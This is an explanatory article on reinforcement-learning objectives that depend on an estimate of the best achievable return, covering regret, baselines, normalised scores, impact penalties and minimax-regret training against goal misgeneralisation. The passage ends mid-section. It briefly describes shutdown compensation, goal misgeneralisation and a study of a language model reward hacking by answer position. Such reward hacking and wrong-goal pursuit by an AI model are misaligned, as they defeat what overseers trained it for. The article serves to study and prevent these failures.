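# Safety objectives that depend on an estimate of the best achievable outcome

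## What does it mean to judge an AI against the best it could have done?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system receives a number called the reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Most training uses that total as it stands. Several other methods, many of them from research on AI safety, score the system by how far it fell short of the best possible result, or by how its result differs from what would have happened had it acted otherwise. These comparisons need a second number, which nobody can observe. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls such numbers reference values, a term that fits whether the number stands for the best achievable result, an average one or the result of a different course of action.

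### Two tasks, one system

Suppose a system faces two tasks. In task A the best achievable total is 10, and the system gets 6. In task B the best is 4, and the system gets 3.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives full definitions of the standard terms used here. A system's policy is its rule for choosing actions. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and the return is the total reward from that episode. Returns vary between episodes because the policy and the environment may both involve chance, so theorists use the value, which is the expected (average) return from a given state under a given policy. The 6 and the 3 are values, and the 10 and the 4 are the corresponding optimal values. The optimal value, written V* and read "V-star", is the highest value any policy could reach. Regret is the optimal value minus the value of the system's policy.

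| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value (V*) | 10 | 4 |
| Value the system attains | 6 | 3 |
| Regret | 4 | 1 |
| Share of the optimum | 60% | 75% |

Most definitions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so a quick success counts for more than a slow one. In Murphy's example of a small corridor world, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The best move is then worth 1 from the square next to the goal, 0.9 from one square further back and 0.81 from two squares further back. Tasks A and B don't use discounting.

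Single actions can also have values. Suppose task A opens with a fork, and the system turns left half the time and right half the time. It collects 8 on average after a left turn and 4 after a right turn. These are the actions' Q-values, meaning the expected return from taking each action first and following the policy afterwards. Their average is the system's value, 6. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus that average, so turning left has an advantage of +2 and turning right an advantage of −2.

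A perfect player would do better down either path, collecting 10 after a left turn and 5 after a right turn. These totals are the optimal Q-values, written Q*. The optimal advantage is Q* minus V*, the best achievable total, which is 10 here, so it is 0 for left and −5 for right. It is never above zero, because no action beats the best one. A designer can use the ordinary advantage to find actions that improve on what the system currently does, and the optimal advantage to measure how much an action loses even if every later move is perfect.

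Regret is the sum of what the system loses with each action. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) states this exactly in a corollary, where a policy's regret equals the expected total, over all its steps, of V* minus the Q* of the action it took. In task A, the system loses 5 at the fork on half of its attempts, or 2.5 on average. It loses another 2 through later mistakes on the left path and another 1 on the right, or 1.5 on average. The two averages add up to the regret of 4.

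### Why nobody can observe V*

A designer can easily measure the system's own value by running its policy many times and averaging the returns. This doesn't work for V*, because V* is the average return of a policy that nobody has yet. Murphy calls finding the value of a given policy "policy evaluation" and finding V*, Q* or an optimal policy "policy optimization". Policy optimization is the problem that training is meant to solve, so a designer who already knew how to get 10 in task A would have little reason to train a system on it.

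Exact methods do exist for small problems. One of them, value iteration, begins with any guess at the value of every state and then improves all the guesses in repeated sweeps, using the rule

V(s) ← max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state) ],

where R is the immediate reward and γ the discount factor. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. With γ at 0.9, 44 sweeps bring the error below one per cent of where it began. But a sweep has to visit every state, and it requires full knowledge of how the environment responds to every action. Marklund and colleagues discuss a model of the building game Minecraft with a billion cells and 440 possible contents for each, which makes 440 to the power of a billion states. Another method, Q-learning, does without the knowledge of the environment and learns from experience. Its guarantee of reaching Q* holds for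 problems small enough to store in a table, and only if the system tries every action in every state without end.

In a simple maze with a visible layout, a shortest-path search finds the exact optimum, so researchers can use such mazes to check their estimates. According to *No Regrets* (2024), computing regret is intractable in complex settings because it requires an optimal policy for each level (one configuration of a training environment, such as one maze). Existing methods therefore use proxies for regret, several of which *TRACED* (2025) lists. The harm a poor proxy does depends on where it enters the objective.

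The best achievable outcome also depends on what the imagined competitor knows. Someone with a map walks straight to the exit of a maze, while someone without one has to search. If V* is what someone with the map can achieve, even a perfect searcher has some regret. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in their main analysis by assuming that the policy can observe which level it is in. When the policy observes less, their guarantee has to allow for the smallest regret any single policy could achieve.

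### Why designers want it anyway

A raw return doesn't show whether the system performed poorly or the task was hard. The system's return of 3 in task B is lower than its 6 in task A, but it earned three quarters of the 4 points available in B and only 6 of the 10 available in A. If the best possible return in B were 40, a return of 3 would be a failure.

On one fixed task, minimizing regret is the same as maximizing return, because V* is constant whatever the system does. The same is true of an average over a fixed mix of tasks. V* matters when a trainer chooses between tasks by their scores or optimizes for the worst case. A trainer looking for the lowest return would choose task B, where the system has 1 point left to gain, while one looking for the highest regret would choose task A, where it has 4.

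In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained one program, the adversary, to design mazes for another program to solve. When the adversary was rewarded for lowering the solver's return, it built mazes with unreachable goals, from which the solver could learn nothing. Rewarding the adversary for regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the solver's return, removes this incentive because regret is zero when the goal is unreachable. The adversary then has to find mazes that are hard for the solver but possible to solve. Dennis and colleagues used a second solver's return to estimate the best achievable return.

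They also proved a result that explains much of the appeal of minimising worst-case regret. Suppose that outcomes divide into clear successes and clear failures, with a wider gap between the two groups than within either, and that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then the policy that minimises worst-case regret also succeeds on all of those levels. Maximising the worst-case return does not guarantee this. If even one level is impossible, the worst case is a failure for every policy, and the objective gives no reason to prefer a policy that succeeds on the other levels.

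### The methods that need a reference value

Six families of method recur in the literature. Three of them compare the system with an optimum or an estimate of one.

*Regret objectives* train the system on the levels where its regret is highest, to reduce the worst case. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) expresses this aim as a two-player game, min over policies π of max over levels θ of Regret(π, θ). The underlying decision rule, minimax regret, goes back to Leonard Savage in 1951. Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply it to a safety problem, using the example of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that has only learned to go to the corner gets a good average return. But its regret is high in the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, and a regret-maximizing adversary will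 keep producing those mazes.

*Preference models based on regret* are a way to interpret human feedback. A person watches two clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one, and a model infers what the person wants from many such choices. The usual model assumes that people pick the clip with more reward. A regret-based model assumes that they pick the clip in which the system falls less far short of the best it could have done. If the system earns more reward in task A but comes closer to the best possible result in task B, people who fit the usual model would tend to prefer the run in A, while those who fit the regret-based model would tend to prefer the run in B.

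*Normalised scores* rescale returns so that an estimated worst is 0 and an estimated best is 1, which lets researchers average across tasks with different scales. If the worst return is 0 in both tasks, the system scores 0.6 in A and 0.75 in B. The end points are often set by convention. Marklund and colleagues give the example of 2015 work by Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues, which set random play's score to 0 and a human's score to 1, so a system could score above 1.

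*Group-relative advantages*, which are used to train language models, compare each response's score with the mean score of its group. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and a grader scores them. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, and each response lies half a point above or below it. The mean estimates the model's current value on that prompt, not V*, so a response can score above the mean and still be far from the best possible answer.

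The remaining two families use a counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what would have happened under other circumstances. *Impact penalties* subtract from the reward a measure of how much the system has changed its surroundings, often by comparison with a world in which it did nothing. Some versions measure the change in attainable value, which is the optimal value of some other goal from the present state, so they need an estimate of an optimum as well as a counterfactual. *Shutdown compensation* aims to make a system neutral about being switched off. At the moment of shutdown, it gives the system a reward equal to what it would have expected to collect by continuing. Nobody can observe that amount, because the shutdown prevents the system from collecting it.

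Marklund and colleagues argue that the optimum is the wrong reference value for some safety questions, because the distance from the best outcome does not show whether a result did good or harm. Suppose people would have achieved 7 on task A without an AI system. The system's 6 then did harm. If people would have achieved only 2, the same 6 would be a large gain. Regret, the distance from the best, is 4 in both cases. For these questions they propose the baseline value, which is the value attained if nobody deploys the system. Using it does not require anyone to solve the task, though a designer still has to estimate what would have happened without the system.

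### Two meanings of "baseline"

The word "baseline" has two established uses in this field, and they have little in common.

A policy-gradient baseline is a number that a training algorithm subtracts from the return to reduce noise in its updates. Policy-gradient methods make an action more or less likely in proportion to the return that followed it. At the fork in task A, where left and right are equally likely, a standard form of the update changes the system's tendency to turn left by half the return after a left turn, and by minus half the return after a right turn. If left always returns 8 and right always returns 4, the updates are +4 and −2, which average +1. Subtracting a baseline of 6 from each return makes both updates +1, which removes the noise without changing the average.

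This works for any number that does not depend on the action chosen. The probabilities of the available actions always add up to one, so raising one lowers the others, and the effect of a constant cancels on average. Murphy gives the proof and notes that the usual choice is the policy's own value (6 in the example), which turns the quantity in the update into the advantage.

An impact baseline is the state or trajectory with which an impact penalty compares the system's effects. For a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in it, the baseline might be the room as the robot found it, or the room as it would be by now if the robot had stood still. If a child breaks the vase while the robot is at work, the broken vase counts as a change from the first baseline, and the robot can lower its penalty by gluing the vase together. The vase would be broken in the second baseline too, so there the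 repair counts as a change. The designer's choice of baseline therefore affects which behaviour the penalty favours.

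## When does a wrong estimate change what the system is trained to do?

Any estimate of the best achievable result is likely to be somewhat wrong. How the error affects training depends on whether the objective subtracts the estimate from the return, divides by it, sets a target with it or uses it to choose between tasks. If a designer puts task A's best total at 14 when it is actually 10, the system may learn the same behaviour as it would with the correct figure, or it may learn to take bad gambles.

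A failure is mild if the error slows learning or lowers true performance roughly in proportion to the error's size. True performance is the return on the task itself, regardless of the score the objective computes from it. A failure is severe if an error of a size the estimator regularly produces reverses which behaviour the training rewards, or leaves the system worse than if the designer had not used the method.

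### One fixed task

Because minimising regret on a single fixed task amounts to maximising return, an error in V* has no effect on training there. Write V̂ for the designer's estimate and V(π) for the value of a policy π, so that the estimated regret is V̂ − V(π). The difference in estimated regret between two policies is then

[V̂ − V(π₁)] − [V̂ − V(π₂)] = V(π₂) − V(π₁),

and the estimate has dropped out. The system's present policy in task A is worth 6. Suppose another policy is worth 8. Estimates of 6, 10 and 14 give the present policy a regret of 0, 4 and 8, and the other policy a regret of −2, 2 and 6. The better policy leads by 2 each time. A regret of −2 is impossible, so it shows that the estimate is too low, but the ranking is still right.

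The same holds for a fixed mix of tasks. If tasks A and B each make up half the mix, underestimating the best achievable outcome on A by 4 lowers every policy's average regret by 2, so it doesn't change how the policies compare.

A wrong estimate leaves the training goal unchanged only if the estimate is the same for every policy, the mix of tasks doesn't depend on it, and the designer doesn't alter the difference between the estimate and the policy's value. A designer might round negative differences up to zero because true regret is never negative. But if A's best is set at 6, policies worth 6 and 8 would then both score 0, so training would not favor the better one.

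### The policy-gradient baseline theorem

Policy-gradient training tolerates errors in its baseline for a related reason. After each sampled action a, the algorithm moves the policy's parameters by (R − b) ∇log π(a). Here R is the return, b is the baseline, π(a) is the probability of the action, and ∇log π(a) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that action more likely. The baseline's expected contribution is b times

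E[∇log π(a)] = Σ π(a) · ∇π(a)/π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

Differentiating the logarithm puts π(a) in the denominator, and averaging over the system's own choices multiplies by π(a), so the two cancel and leave the slope of the total probability, which is zero. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives this proof for a constant baseline and credits the result to a 1992 paper by Williams. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues explain in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the baseline may also vary from state to state, provided it is the same for every action within a state.

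At the fork in task A, a baseline of 6 made both updates +1. If the designer subtracts 14 instead, the update to the system's tendency to turn left is −3 after a left turn and +5 after a right turn. The average is still +1, but the individual updates are noisier, with a variance of (14 − 6)²/4 = 16 instead of zero. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2001), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, show that, in general, the variance equals the lowest achievable variance plus a weighted squared distance between the baseline and the best one. This failure is mild because the added noise only slows learning.

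### Where the theorem stops applying

The two factors of π(a) cancel only if the samples come from the policy that the algorithm is updating. Training on such samples is called on-policy, and training on another policy's samples is called off-policy. Developers of language models often reuse old responses, or generate new ones in a separate process that uses an older version of the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) proves that the baseline changes the objective in off-policy training. A positive baseline pushes the policy away from the one that produced the data, and a negative baseline pulls it closer.

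Suppose the data for task A come from an old policy that turned left half the time, while the current policy turns left with probability p. With a baseline of 14, the expected change in the tendency to turn left is

½(1 − p)(8 − 14) − ½p(4 − 14) = 8p − 3.

This is negative whenever p is below three eighths. A system that starts there turns left less and less until it always turns right, which earns half as much. Any baseline between 4 and 8 avoids the problem, because training then makes left turns more likely and right turns less likely. A baseline of 14 adds only noise on-policy, but here it can reverse what the system learns. Le Roux and colleagues saw the problem in practice when they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on grade-school mathematics problems. The plain method lost a lot of accuracy as the model moved away from the policy that had generated its data.

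One remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each sample by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. This restores the theorem, but a long response has one such ratio per step, and the variance of their product typically grows exponentially with length. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) searched a broad class of updates for alternatives that leave the best policy unchanged once training reaches it. They proved that, without importance weights over the whole response, such an update needs both a penalty for straying from a reference model and a baseline equal to the "optimal soft value", the best achievable expected return after subtracting the penalty.

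The baseline is then an estimate of an optimum, and an error in it matters. But once the policy is optimal, the mean penalised return over the recorded responses equals the optimal soft value, at least in deterministic environments. Cao and colleagues also found that deliberately setting the baseline slightly too low pulls the policy towards the recorded data, which guards against overrating responses that the data rarely include. This shift let them guarantee performance close to that of any policy the data cover well, whereas their guarantee without it required data that covered every policy under consideration.

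The theorem also assumes that R is the full return. To reduce noise, many algorithms observe only the first few rewards and substitute a value estimate for the rest. The quantity in the update is then r + γV̂(next state) − V̂(present state). Tucker and colleagues point out that an error in the estimate generally biases this update, though it would be harmless with full returns. The error in V̂(present state) still cancels, but the error in V̂(next state) doesn't, because the next state depends on the action. If the system values the left path in task A at 3 when it is worth 8, and values the right path correctly at 4, training will favour turning right.

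Even when every assumption holds, the theorem covers only the expected update at one moment. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied whole training runs. In one experiment, the system chose repeatedly between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, with the baseline set to −1. Both rewards lie above −1, so whichever action the system took became more likely. At three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs took the worse action a few times early on and never recovered.

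In a task with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines, set 0.5 above and 0.5 below the value that minimizes variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some with the lower one settled on the second best. Noise doesn't explain the difference, because both baselines produce the same variance. A baseline that is too high makes the system less likely to repeat the action it just took, which slows learning but keeps it exploring. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) also attributes the benefit of using the policy's value as the baseline mainly to less aggressive updates and secondarily to reduced variance.

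These experiments used natural policy gradients, a variant that makes larger updates after unlikely actions. Chung and colleagues proved a more favourable convergence result for ordinary policy gradients in the two-action task. A baseline of −1 is also lower than any reward in the task, so an average of observed returns would never produce it.

### Choosing tasks, dividing and setting targets

Errors in V* matter more when an objective does anything other than subtract the estimate on one task. The table shows what happens when the designer estimates 6 or 14 for task A instead of 10, but estimates task B correctly.

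| Estimate of A's best total | 6 | 10 (true) | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated regret in A | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Estimated regret in B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Task with the higher regret | B | A | A |
| Share of the estimated best attained in A | 100% | 60% | 43% |
| Target of 90% of the best in A | 5.4 | 9 | 12.6 |

A trainer who picks the task with the higher regret chooses A if the estimate is correct. With an estimate of 6, the regret in A falls to 0 and all the training goes to B, where the system has less to gain. The choice changes once the estimate for A drops below 7, or if the trainer estimates A correctly but puts B's best outcome above 7. If both estimates are too high by the same amount, the trainer still chooses A, because only a difference between the errors can change the choice.

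If every regret estimate is within e of the truth, the level that looks worst has a true regret at most 2e below the highest, because the trainer can overrate one level by e and underrate another by e. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a corresponding result for training against the worst case, in which the guarantee weakens linearly as the adversary's choice of levels gets worse. Small errors therefore do limited damage. But the bound depends on the largest error on any level, so one badly misjudged level is enough to make it useless.

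On a single fixed task, dividing by a wrong estimate doesn't change which policies score best, as long as the estimate is positive. When scores are summed across tasks, the estimates also determine how much a point in each task counts. If the best achievable scores are 10 in task A and 4 in task B, correct estimates make a point worth 0.1 in A and 0.25 in B. A change to the policy that gains 2 points in A and loses 1 in B then lowers the sum by 0.05, so training discourages it. If the designer underestimates A's best score as 6, a point in A is worth about 0.17 and the same change raises the sum by about 0.08, so training favors it.

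The underestimate that removed A from a regret-based trainer's list therefore gives A extra weight when the designer divides by the estimate. An error of the same size also distorts the score more where the optimum is small. Underestimating by 1 raises the system's score from 0.6 to 0.67 in A, but from 0.75 to 1 in B. If the divisor varies with the outcome, dividing can change the best behaviour even on a single prompt. For example, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that dividing by a group's standard deviation made a model's probability forecasts overconfident.

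When the system only has to reach a target, a small change in the estimate can abruptly change what it is trained to do. Suppose it passes if it reaches 90% of the estimated best total in A. The true best is 10, so the correct target is 9. If the estimate is 6, the target is 5.4. The system already scores 6, so training gives it no incentive to improve. Overestimates do little damage up to about 11.1, where the target reaches 10 and only perfect play passes. If the estimate is 14, the target is 12.6, which no policy can reach on average, so an agent that keeps working until its average meets the target will never stop.

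If single episodes involve chance, an unreachable target can also lead the system to take a bad gamble. Suppose task A offers a safe route that always returns 10 and a bet that returns 13 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.3. If the target is 9, the safe route always meets it and the bet meets it one time in ten. If the target is 12.6, only the bet can meet it, so a system that maximises its chance of meeting the target will take the bet. An overestimate of 40% has reversed the ranking and reduced the average return by nearly nine tenths.

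### Subtracting a number that depends on the action

Suppose a designer judges each turn at the fork by how far the system falls short of the best it could have done after that turn. The system earns 8 out of a possible 10 on the left, a shortfall of 2, and 4 out of a possible 5 on the right, a shortfall of 1. Training that minimises the shortfall will teach the system to turn right, where it earns half as much. This happens even though every estimate is correct, because the better action is measured against a higher best outcome.

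In policy-gradient training, a standard correction repairs this. For a baseline φ(a) that varies with the action, Tucker and colleagues add back the slope of its average, ∇E[φ(a)]. At the fork, the uncorrected expected update is −0.25, which favours turning right. The average of φ is 10p + 5(1 − p), where p is the probability of turning left, and its slope when p is one half is 1.25. Adding this to the update gives +1, the same expected update as with no baseline.

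This correction removes the reference value's effect on the choice of action, so a designer who wants that effect cannot use it. An impact penalty, for example, is meant to make some actions less attractive than others. An error in the estimate for one action then changes that action's score by the error times the penalty's weight. How serious this is depends on the margin between the actions. Left beats right by 4 at the fork, so an error that favours right by 3 leaves the ranking unchanged, while one that favours it by 5 reverses the ranking.

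The dependence on the action can be hard to see. If one response affects the scores of the others in its group, the group's mean score depends on that response, even though the mean looks like an ordinary baseline. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that ended up further from its target than before training for this reason.

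### Why some estimates run high and others run low

So far the errors have been arbitrary, but the common methods of estimating an optimum err in predictable directions. One method is to estimate the value of every option and take the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate when chance has inflated it.

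Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this bias for n equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). If a designer compares five strategies for task A that are all worth 10, with errors of up to 3 in either direction, the highest estimate will average 12. With more strategies, that average rises towards 13.

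The bias is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest. Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2020) reproduces an example in which an analyst estimates the values of three options that are all worth zero, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, that option is worth 0.85 less than its estimate. In a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that this shortfall is 0.54 when the options' true values lie 1 apart and 0.07 when they lie 3 apart. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

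Q-learning takes such a maximum at every step and uses the result in the estimate for the step before, so the bias can accumulate. This matters because the system reaches its goal by following the differences in value that discounting creates between neighbouring states, and these differences are small. Thrun and Schwartz considered a task with a final reward of 1 and assumed the largest possible bias at every step along the best path. With five actions and errors of up to 0.075, they expected Q-learning to fail once the discount factor exceeded about 0.95. In their simulated robot experiments, one version of the learner often gave actions values at least 10 above their targets, although no action could be worth more than 1.

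*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed that the bias can reverse a decision. A simulated gambler could place any of 170 one-dollar roulette bets, each losing about 5 cents on average, or walk away for a fixed payoff of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at more than $22 with one schedule of learning rates, and at more than $9 with a better one. Chance variation could not inflate the value of walking away to match, because that payoff never varies, so a gambler who trusted these values would always bet.

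Van Hasselt's remedy is to split the data in two, choose the best-looking option with one half, and estimate its value with the other. Luck in the first half then no longer inflates the estimate. The estimate is now biased downward, because the second half gives the chosen option's true value on average, and no option is worth more than the best one. If two strategies for task A are worth 10 and 8, and using the first half leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time, the estimate averages 9.5 instead of 10.

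In the roulette game, this method came close to the true values much sooner than Q-learning did. In a small grid world, its estimate of the starting position's value was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's, but it found much better policies. A system can act well on inaccurate values if it ranks its options correctly.

Another common estimate of V* is the best result that anyone has achieved so far. This also tends to be too low if the result is a policy's average over many fresh episodes, since no policy's value exceeds V*. Dennis and colleagues' second solver supplies such an estimate, which is too low whenever that solver plays imperfectly. But a record set in a single lucky episode can be too high. In the version of task A with the bet, one win sets a record of 13, above the true optimum of 10, and the record stays there however many bets the system loses afterwards.

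The direction of the bias affects whether a trainer who selects tasks by regret will discover the mistake. If the system scores 6 on task A and has never done better, a trainer who uses the best result so far as the estimate will calculate a regret of 0, even if a higher score is possible. The trainer then moves to task B, and without more attempts at A the estimate cannot rise. An overestimate keeps the trainer on task A, where further attempts may show that the supposed optimum is out of reach. But the upward bias is largest where the estimates are noisiest and many options are close in value, so a trainer who relies on the highest estimate will tend to favour those tasks whether or not the system has anything left to learn there.

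## Does training against regret prevent wrong goals when the best return must be estimated?

The tasks a trainer chooses can determine which goal a system learns, as well as how skilled it becomes. Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a system stays skilled in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first empirical demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They describe an agent that still avoids obstacles competently but navigates to the wrong place.

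Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner-seeking mouse is an example. In nearly all of its training mazes, going to the corner and going to the cheese require the same moves, so they earn the same reward. If the cheese can be anywhere after training, the mouse will still run efficiently to the corner, even when the cheese is elsewhere.

Only the rare training mazes with the cheese elsewhere penalise the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these levels "distinguishing". In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is perfect for the wrong goal scores more than a fixed amount C below the best return for the true goal. In an ordinary level, every policy that is perfect for the wrong goal is also perfect for the true one.

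Language models can fail in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was right for every question, but the model learned to choose answers by position, which a question with the answer B would have revealed.

### Why a high average return permits the wrong goal

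Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels, but in practice stops somewhat short of the maximum. Let ε be that shortfall, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of revealing levels in the mix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if α is no larger than ε, some policy that perfectly pursues the wrong goal still counts as near-optimal.

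The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the wrong goal on every level, so it loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each revealing level. Its average loss during training is therefore at most α, which is within the permitted ε. If a share β of the levels after training are revealing, its average loss after training is more than β × C.

Suppose one training maze in 1,000 is revealing and training stops once the average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. A mouse that always runs to the corner falls at most 0.001 short of the best average, so it meets that standard. If every maze after training is revealing, with C at 0.9, the same mouse falls more than 0.9 short.

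The theorem shows that the wrong goal is possible, not that training will find it. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect it in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They model training as a Bayesian process that trades a policy's average regret against its complexity. A simple policy with higher regret can beat a complex one with lower regret until the number of training episodes, n, is large enough that

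n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in average regret).

When few levels distinguish the two goals, the policies differ little in average regret, so training favours the simpler one for longer. If "go to the corner" is simpler than "go to the cheese" and does worse in only one maze in 1,000, the difference is at most 0.001.

Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction on an open 11-by-11 grid, with the cheese at a random position in 60% of episodes and in the corner in the rest. In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random. It then switched abruptly to heading for the corner, passing through the cheese when it was on the way, and later switched to heading straight for the cheese. The average complexity estimate over 25 models rose from 28 to 126 to 329 across the three stages. A designer who stopped training at the middle stage would have had a corner-seeking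 mouse, even though the cheese was at a random position in most episodes. Some other settings skipped the middle stage. The exact link between the Bayesian model and ordinary gradient training is still an open problem.

A wrong goal may partly persist even if training later adds levels that reveal it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 96 maze agents to seek one coloured shape and then another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second stage never rewarded.

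### Why a low worst-case regret rules it out

Dennis and colleagues connect methods of choosing training levels to classical rules for making decisions when probabilities are unknown. Training on random levels follows Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. Training for the best worst-case return follows Wald's maximin rule, and their own method follows Savage's minimax regret rule.

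Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return is within ε of the best on any mix of levels it might meet after training. This result does not depend on the share of revealing levels in training.

A policy that can see which level it is in can respond perfectly to each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy is within ε of that minimum, so its regret is at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one it encounters after training. If ε is 0.01, a mouse that loses 0.9 in even one maze fails the test, however rare that maze is. Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best on every possible mix has a worst-case regret within ε of the lowest possible.

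The theorem requires that the system can train on levels that reveal the wrong goal once the adversary finds them, and that the reward is correct on those levels. The designer does not need to know what the wrong goal is or which levels reveal it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly such unusual cases. If no revealing level is available before deployment, the designer needs another approach, such as letting the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues (2024) explored in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*.

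The theorem also assumes that the adversary always finds the highest regret. If it only gets within η of the highest, the guaranteed shortfall grows from ε to ε + η. If regret estimates are always within 0.05 of the truth, η is at most 0.10, so with ε at 0.01 the policy is within 0.11 of the best. The loss is mild, but a single badly misjudged level removes the guarantee, and a designer has the least evidence about the best return on revealing levels that the system has never solved.

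Training for the best worst-case return does not protect against this, because it rewards the adversary for impossible levels, as Dennis and colleagues found. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can satisfy this objective even if its return on easy levels is no higher than the best return possible on the hardest level. When they rewarded the adversary for low returns, about 80% of the mazes it collected were unsolvable for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of newly generated ordinary mazes. The resulting policies performed badly even on ordinary levels. They suspect the main cause was levels where the policy never earned any reward and so had nothing to learn from.

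### The experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments, each a 13-by-13 maze with walls placed at random on about a quarter of the squares. They varied the share of revealing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested every trained policy on 256 revealing levels.

| Environment | Ordinary levels | Revealing levels | Wrong goal | Share of revealing levels at which random training succeeded |
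|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys for their own sake | About 10% |

The experiments compared three ways of choosing levels. Domain randomisation draws new levels at random from the training mix. Robust prioritised level replay, or PLR, also draws random levels, but it stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains only on those. ACCEL adds a further step: it makes a dozen small random changes to stored levels, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the results that have high estimated regret. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one, so ACCEL could make new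 revealing levels only by editing those it had already found.

Both regret-based methods subtract the policy's latest average return from an estimate of the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two estimates. One was the highest return the system had achieved on that level, which a trainer can record in any environment. The other came from an exact solver written for these mazes. In the two cheese environments, the solver finds the length d of the shortest path and calculates the best return as 0.999 to the power d − 1, where 0.999 is the discount factor. In Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests.

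Random training failed whenever revealing levels were rarer than the shares in the table. The failing policies still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the wrong goal in revealing ones, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than lost their skill. More training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, with 0.1% revealing levels, random training gradually overcame the wrong goal when it continued past the standard 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of random training did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

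The exact thresholds depend on the design of the environments. In Cheese on a Dish, the policy's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, to make the wrong goal easier to learn. When the dish's position was encoded only once, even random training was fairly robust at low shares. Extra copies made random training much worse but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

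With the exact solver, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three environments at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. PLR was less robust because it can only replay levels it has already drawn, while ACCEL can fill its collection with variations on a few revealing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods succeeded with 1% revealing levels whichever estimate they used, while random training needed about 10%.

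When the training mix contained no revealing levels, the main version of ACCEL had none to multiply. Even with that mix, a variant whose edits could move the cheese anywhere filled its collection with revealing levels and prevented the wrong goal. The designer still has to give the adversary a way to reach revealing levels, through either the training mix or edits.

### Why the highest return so far failed in Keys and Chests

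In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than random training when it used the highest return so far to estimate the best achievable return. The same adversary succeeded with the exact solver, so the estimate caused the failure.

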